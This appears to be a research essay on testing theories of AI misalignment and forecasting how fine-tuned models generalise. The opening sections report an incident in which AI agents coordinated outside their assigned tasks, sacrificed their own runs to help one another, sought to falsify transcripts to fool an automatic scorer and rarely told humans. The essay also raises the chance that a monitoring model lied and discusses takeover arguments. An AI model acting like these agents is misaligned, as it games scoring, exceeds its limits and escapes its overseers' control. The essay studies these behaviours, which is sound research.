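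The sacrifices are more informative. Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to give the others information. An agent that sought only reward on its own task would not do this if it still had a good chance of passing. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a risky experiment because it might have spoiled the agent's own result.

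Reward-seeking is also consistent with the real sacrifices. Redwood Research had pointed out that developers may base a single reward on the work of many agents, and an agent trained this way might count the group's success as its own. One researcher told the investigators that some of the agents' training had involved collaboration. Such training fits a kludge equally well, since the agents might have just learned a habit of helping. Records of how OpenAI rewarded collaboration would help to decide between these explanations, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

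The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving humans, and what they found was weak. The agents did want to falsify their transcripts, but in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. This is some evidence against scheming, particularly as the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their written reasoning. It is weaker evidence against a schemer skilled enough to keep its plans out of that reasoning. The agents also rarely considered telling a human what was going on. The investigators found only three to six such cases in all the transcripts, and in none of them did the agent tell anyone.

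### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk and colleagues could not read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' reasons for joining. The model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the analysis was "very credulous" and tended to adopt the reasoning of the agents it was studying. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that the model lied. The investigators saw no sign of this but were not confident that they would have noticed.

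Learning about the scorer was a means to an end, and even an accurate summary of the agents' reasoning would leave open what that end was. To find out, researchers would need to change the situation. They could give similar agents an impossible task and truthfully tell them that it won't be scored. If the agents believed this, reward-seekers should lose interest, whereas agents with a trained habit of persisting might carry on. The investigators could not try anything like this on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

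Some commentators thought the incident had been predicted. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels at once. But one of the investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, written before the incident, has a better claim to have anticipated it, since it says that current misalignment "increasingly resembles" fitness-seeking. However, that statement describes a trend, not how likely agents were to cooperate on this scale or give up their own chances for each other. The predictions in the table above were also reconstructed after the results were known.

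### Claims about systems that do not exist yet

The dispute is sharper for claims about much more capable AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables and analogies instead of a testable theory. They argue that a theory about current training methods should also predict something about current systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence.

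Yudkowsky and Soares list examples of current systems behaving badly, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. They say we would expect this behaviour if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit human drives better. Neither side had defined in advance what an alien drive would look like, so the examples cannot settle the disagreement.

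Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the friendliness of most chatbots reveals little about their motives, because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. If two theories of a model's motives both give friendly behaviour a probability of 0.99, observing it does not change the odds between them. Barnett and colleagues say that one could use this argument to dismiss any evidence of good character. In their example, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody trained the coworker by rewarding every display of kindness, and we have long experience of how coworkers behave.

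It can be consistent to discount good behaviour while counting bad behaviour as evidence, because bad behaviour that persists despite training against it is more surprising if AI systems are easy to make nice than if they are hard to make nice. But this argument works only for behaviour that developers actually trained against. If the training rewarded cheating by mistake, cheating shows only that the model learned what it was rewarded for.

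A commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable. An argument can be sound before anyone has observed its conclusion, but its premises still need support. A premise about what gradient descent produces is an empirical claim about networks, and researchers can examine it in small ones.

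### Optimists owe predictions too

Barnett and colleagues also extrapolate. They argue that what a system learns to value should closely match its training, because gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network, whereas natural selection could shape human motives only coarsely, through genes. They also expect developers to keep making systems safer by finding and fixing problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The coin-seeking agents that ran past the coin, and the models that became malicious after training on insecure code, show that the match is not always close. A defender can reply that better training data would have prevented both results. The optimists' view is as hard to refute as the one they criticise unless they specify how often such failures may occur and how serious they may be.

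The July incident illustrates this difficulty. Pessimists can point out that hundreds of agents knowingly broke out of their assigned task. Optimists can reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, that this resembles the reward hacking Barnett and colleagues had already listed as a plausible risk, and that OpenAI can now fix the problem. If either side had stated beforehand how likely such an event was, the incident could have counted as evidence for or against its view.

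Suppose a pessimist had predicted a 10 per cent chance each year of a certain kind of serious incident, and an optimist had predicted 1 per cent. Five years without one would favour the optimist by 0.99⁵/0.9⁵, or about 1.6 to 1. A single incident in the sixth year would then favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, leaving the pessimist ahead by about 6 to 1. Both would need to agree on what counted as an incident, which is the hard part. According to Mother Jones, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. It is hard to say what observation would show that it was really 20 per cent of the way.

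### Untestable in principle and untestable for now

Some pessimists accept that their theory makes few distinctive predictions about current systems, and say this is because the relevant abilities do not exist yet. This defence is fair only if they can describe those abilities independently of the outcome.

| Claim | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| A model that seeks reward will take control of its reward if it believes the offer is honest | Yes, with current models, if researchers can make the offer credible |
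| Systems that can run a company unaided for a year will usually resist being shut down | Not yet, but the claim specifies a kind of system and a result |
| Sufficiently advanced systems will turn against people, where a system that does not is not sufficiently advanced | No, because no result could contradict it |
| Safety methods that work on weak systems will fail on the first system powerful enough to kill everyone | Only indirectly, since nobody would survive to record a confirmation |

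The fourth claim is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about having only one try. The final step may be impossible to test safely, but researchers can test the reasoning behind it earlier. If safety methods tend to fail when systems gain new abilities, methods developed for one generation of models should often fail on the next, before anyone has adapted them. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate systems that are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give researchers many chances to check. Both sides could record which methods they expect to fail on the next generation, and how badly.

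The scheming hypothesis is also testable in principle, even though a competent schemer would behave well while its developers were watching. A schemer would act differently from a well-behaved model if it had a real opportunity to misbehave, and some of its internal computations would presumably differ too. Researchers may not yet be able to create a convincing opportunity or recognise those computations, but their methods may improve. If a defender of the hypothesis insisted that no possible opportunity would tempt the schemer and no examination of its weights would reveal it, the hypothesis would no longer differ from the claim that the model is well behaved.

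## Forecasting generalisation without a full theory

Researchers can forecast how a network will generalise without explaining why, by measuring many trained networks, fitting a pattern to the results and extrapolating it to the next network. These forecasts provide a baseline for testing the theories in the earlier sections. If someone using the persona theory predicts a model's misbehaviour no better than a fitted line does, the theory may still be true, but it has not improved the forecast.

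### Judging a rule by its worst setting

To compare forecasts, we need to score them across many settings, but an average score can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) treats any systematic rule for predicting generalisation as a testable theory and judges it by the setting where it does worst.

They applied this standard to 24 "generalisation measures". Each measure is calculated from a trained network, for example from the size of its weights, and should be higher when the network makes more errors on held-out data. Many derive from theorems like the capacity bounds described earlier. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and compared configurations that differed in only one respect, such as the number of layers. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, which gave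 100 pairs of networks per comparison. A measure's sign error is the share of pairs in which it ranks the two networks in the wrong order.

Suppose a measure has a sign error of zero in 99 comparisons and 100 per cent in one, the step from four layers to five. Its average sign error is only 1 per cent, but it would always mislead an engineer deciding whether to add a fifth layer. Its worst-case sign error, the highest of the 100 values, is 100 per cent.

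All 24 real measures had a worst-case sign error of 100 per cent. This study builds on an earlier one by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, who had averaged over settings, which made some measures look good.

The details of the failures are more useful than the overall verdict. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce errors, but a few based on weight sizes sometimes rose with more data, mostly in small, shallow networks. One of the better measures predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely on the step from four to five. Almost all of its failures involved CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. A defender of that measure could narrow the claim to networks that overfit less and test it on a new dataset.

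Under this standard, adding settings can never improve a theory's worst case, so comparing two theories is fair only over the same settings. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that any useful theory will have a limited scope. A theory's supporters therefore have to state its limits before the test, or they could exclude each failure afterwards. All the held-out data in this study came from the training distribution, so researchers would have to include different kinds of unfamiliar input among the settings to apply the method to OOD generalisation.

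### Accuracy on the line

The simplest way to forecast a classifier's accuracy on a new distribution is to use its accuracy on the old one. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that the two were closely related across many models, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* recounts that models with different architectures, training times, dataset sizes and kinds of regularisation could fall on the same line, but that pretraining could change the line.

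The relationship is a straight line only after a probit transformation (Φ⁻¹), which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 98 per cent becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where one percentage point is a larger proportional change in the number of successes or errors.

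Later work found exceptions. Sanyal and colleagues (2025) studied how noisy data affects the relationship, and Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benchmarks that show it are well designed. An invented example shows why the design matters. Suppose one classifier identifies animals by their shape and is right for 90 per cent of photographs, both in the training distribution and in a new set. Another uses the background and is right for 95 per cent of the training distribution but none of the new photographs. The line through their scores slopes downwards. It would slope upwards if the new photographs kept most of the link between animal and background. An upward line may therefore mean only that the benchmark contains no badly misleading shortcut.

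The line also cannot distinguish between models that do equally well on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 whose scores on pixelated photographs differed, but the line would have given almost the same forecast for all of them.

### A line for personas

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* applies the same idea to fine-tuned language models. Instead of accuracy, it uses the share of a model's answers that show a certain persona. The formula is

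Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained is the share in the domain of the fine-tuning data, p_new is the share in another domain, and α and β are the intercept and slope of the line.

Suppose the intercept is −0.5, the slope is 0.6, and 80 per cent of a model's medical answers are unsafe after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The probit of 80 per cent is 0.84. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 gives almost zero, which is the probit of 50 per cent, so we should expect about half of the model's answers in the other domain to be unsafe.

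The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them transformers and one, Falcon Mamba, with a different architecture. They trained an unsafe persona using dangerous advice on medicine or extreme sports. One answer tells a novice skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and no protective gear. They also trained a sycophantic persona, using legal or medical advice that agrees with whatever the user believes. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then had another language model judge answers in the trained domain and in several others, such as cooking and home repairs.

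For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line fitted the results of all five models with an R² of at least 0.9, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation. These close fits are less impressive given that the learning rates differed by a factor of up to a million. Some models had barely learned the persona and others had learned it thoroughly, so we would expect their results in any two domains to rise together.

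A more demanding test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. Here R² is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the fifth model's average.

| Predictions for a model left out of the fit | Unsafe persona | Sycophantic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median size of the error (root mean square) | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

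The seven failures matter more than the median by the worst-case standard. The lowest R² was −6.81, for OLMo-3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. The predictions were off by only about 14 percentage points, but this model's rate of unsafe cooking answers varied so little that guessing its average would have been much more accurate. OLMo-3's slope from sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. A forecaster could not have anticipated this from the other models' results.

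The rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. When the researchers rescored about 547,000 answers with the stricter method from the original work on emergent misalignment, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.4 to 4.3 per cent. The relationship between the two domains was still linear, but a forecast means little unless it specifies the scoring method.

To use the line, somebody must already have trained several models and tested them in both domains, and have trained the new model and tested it in one. They could then usually just ask the new model some questions about cooking, so the line saves work only where testing in the second domain is difficult or expensive. The line is more useful as a regularity for theories to explain. It does not favour the persona theory in particular, since classifiers show the same pattern and have no personas.

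### Training only some of the layers

Changing the learning rate or limiting the size of the weight changes mostly moved models along the line. A developer who used either method to reduce unsafe cooking advice would also make the model learn the behaviour in its training data less well. To change the line itself, the researchers trained only three consecutive layers of the network.

Training the last three layers on bad medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for home repairs, while training the first three gave 0.63. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains for the unsafe persona, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

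A lower slope does not always mean less unsafe behaviour. The table below uses the formula with an intercept of −0.5 and two invented slopes.

| Unsafe answers in the trained domain | Forecast for the other domain, slope 0.6 | Forecast, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |
| 95% | 69% | 56% |

Training the last layers instead of the first reduces unsafe answers outside the trained domain, but only after the model has learned the unsafe behaviour well. Each comparison paired a run that trained the first layers with one that trained the last, and both had almost the same rate of unsafe answers in the trained domain. Over 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate outside that domain by a median of only 2 percentage points. The median reduction was 28 points where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half of the time in the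 trained domain.

Nobody yet knows why the choice of layers matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the network's activations, as Turner's team did to steer the mouse, worked best in the middle layers and did not reproduce the pattern. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers the researchers trained. But the effect of depth appeared when they fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. This suggests the effect is not specific to personas. The persona theory did not predict the effect, and a theory that did would have an advantage.

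### Markers calculated from familiar data

Calibrating the lines described so far requires results from the new domain. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs using only a network's responses to data from its training distribution. They call these signs markers, by analogy with medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology.

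They trained image networks with five kinds of architecture on CIFAR-10 until each labelled over 99 per cent of the training images correctly. Accuracy on held-out images was between 88 and 95 per cent. They then kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise the classes in CIFAR-100, a collection with different categories. They tested how well the markers predicted this new layer's accuracy. This accuracy is a narrower measure than OOD generalisation as defined earlier, because it shows whether the network's features are useful for a new task, not how the original network behaves on strange inputs.

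The most successful markers describe the geometry of the network's features. Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The images of one class form a cloud of points. The cloud's effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, counting mainly the points that matter for separating the classes. It appears in the formula

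N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension, and R is the effective radius of the clouds. Ψ is the "effective utility", a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when clouds of a given size and dimension are easier to separate. N measures how hard the classes are to tell apart. If we project the clouds at random into a space with fewer dimensions, N is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate them at least half of the time. With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N is about 11. Halving the effective dimension halves N.

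A lower effective dimension therefore makes the original classes easier to separate, but the networks where it was lower did worse on the new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had overspecialised, keeping few features beyond those needed for the ten original classes. The table gives the correlations with accuracy on the new classes.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
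|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Effective dimension has a stronger correlation than accuracy in every row, and its lowest correlation, 0.68, is far above accuracy's lowest. The direction of the relationship was not obvious beforehand. Other researchers had found that compact features go with good accuracy on the original classes, and some had found that such features can transfer well to new classes.

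The researchers compared 18 candidate markers, so they needed a fresh test for the ones they selected. They took 20 architectures from a public library, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. They then used the selected markers to predict which version would transfer better to nine other image collections. In one case, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent, but accuracy at recognising types of aircraft fell from 40 to 23 per cent.

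Chou and colleagues report that choosing a version by the markers was correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for choosing the one with better ImageNet accuracy. There were only two versions, so always choosing the older, less accurate one would have been correct about 63 per cent of the time, which is the baseline the markers should beat. The comparison may also be uneven. The percentages would fit 92 correct out of 126 for the markers and 67 out of 180 for ImageNet accuracy, in which case the markers gave a clear prediction for only 14 of the 20 architectures.

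A marker can also predict generalisation without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose error bound grows with the size of its weights. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the bound about ten times worse but changes none of the classifier's answers. Similarly, a developer who trained networks to have a higher effective dimension might improve the marker without improving transfer.

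### Forecasts before training

Lines and markers both require a trained network. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misbehaviour from the fine-tuning data before anyone trains a model on it. (This is a different Chen from the one whose group found persona vectors.) If such forecasts were accurate, a developer could repair a dataset without first creating a misaligned model.

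Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would noticeably increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery or resisting oversight. The datasets are of three types:

- Ten contain a single flaw in a single field, such as financial forecasts stated with unjustified certainty.
- Six contain harmless questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy and law.
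- Sixteen are based on real fine-tuning data, most of them with 10 to 50 per cent flawed examples mixed in.

To find out which kinds of misbehaviour emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. In one question, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and only one of the four answers applauds the idea. Misbehaviour counts as having emerged if the model chooses the bad answers significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

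The main test used the five most capable models with datasets that the forecasters had not learned from. Misbehaviour emerged in about 22 per cent of its 426 cases. The main score was AUROC, which here is the chance that a forecaster rates a random case in which misbehaviour emerged as riskier than a random one in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
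| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| Past frequency of each kind of misbehaviour | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

The frontier models did poorly. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent of the time. All 17 models ranked the cases less well than a rule that uses no information about the dataset, only how often each kind of misbehaviour has emerged before.

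The decomposed forecaster divides the problem into parts. A language model samples the dataset and writes a short report on its flaws. Another model reads the report and some of the examples, then scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines four numbers into a probability:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
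- how coherently the dataset pushes towards it
- how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour in general
- how often the target model already chose the bad answers before fine-tuning.

The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, a moderate improvement on the score of about 0.17 from always answering 22 per cent. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22 per cent, because its probabilities did not match how often misbehaviour emerged.

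### What multiple-choice questions miss

The forecaster predicts which answers a model will select from a list, but the model might answer differently in its own words. Also, in 15 per cent of the cases with flawed data that counted as emergence, the rate at which the model chose bad answers rose by less than one percentage point. Leaving such cases out of the test hardly affected the scores.

One attempt to use the forecasts suggests that the choice of measurement matters. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's warnings to remove about a quarter of the examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. Four models did better on the multiple-choice questions when fine-tuned on the remaining examples than on the full set, though usually only slightly. For GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random worked even better.

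They also tested GPT-4.1 in open conversation. Another model talked to it for up to 30 turns, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how worrying its behaviour was. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the examples, and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered ones. The difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned models is too small to distinguish from chance. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so they do not show whether the method would work for reinforcement learning.

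### Whether the forecasts support persona explanations

Chen and colleagues took the idea of measuring breadth from persona explanations of emergent misalignment. If flawed data make a model adopt a broadly misaligned character, misbehaviour should spread well beyond the data's topic. The breadth score correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that emerged and had the largest weight in the regression, 2.40 compared with 0.96 for past frequency.

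The large weight is misleading because the breadth score is the highest of a dataset's 16 coherence scores, which makes the two signals almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.97. When the researchers removed breadth and refitted the regression, AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.809. (The starting figure is slightly below 0.801 because they fitted these versions to less data.) Removing both signals, so that the forecaster no longer used the dataset's contents, lowered AUROC to 0.736. Removing past frequency lowered it to 0.655.

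Reading the data matters more than these totals suggest. The past frequency of a misbehaviour is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer predict which of several datasets will cause deception. For comparisons within one kind of misbehaviour, past frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.5, and the full forecaster had 0.79.

Knowing how strongly a dataset pushes towards its worst kind of misbehaviour helps to forecast how a model will generalise. The persona theory implies this, but so does the rival theory that "give harmful answers" is easier to learn than a narrow rule. Somebody with no theory might also expect worse data to produce a worse model. The forecaster's success therefore gives persona explanations little support over the alternatives.

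The benchmark also lacks the cases that would tell them apart. The answers in its flawed datasets are bad, even when the flaws are subtle. None of these datasets resembles the archaic bird names or the *Terminator* data, where only a character connects the training examples to the later behaviour.

A more direct comparison may already be possible, because the model that scores coherence also rates each dataset for persona and for "dose". The forecaster does not use these ratings. If forecasts based on the persona rating were more accurate than those based on the dose rating, that would be some evidence that character matters beyond the amount of bad material.

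A theory could also improve on the baseline. Only one of the forecaster's four signals concerns the target model, and it contributes little. Yet up to 40 per cent of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset, though some of that is noise. The persona theory should help predict this variation, because what a dataset implies about the Assistant depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could add the measurement proposed earlier to the regression as a fifth signal. It compares the probability each model assigns to the training answers under a malicious and a harmless persona. If AUROC rose clearly above 0.80 on new models and datasets, the persona theory would have improved on the baseline.
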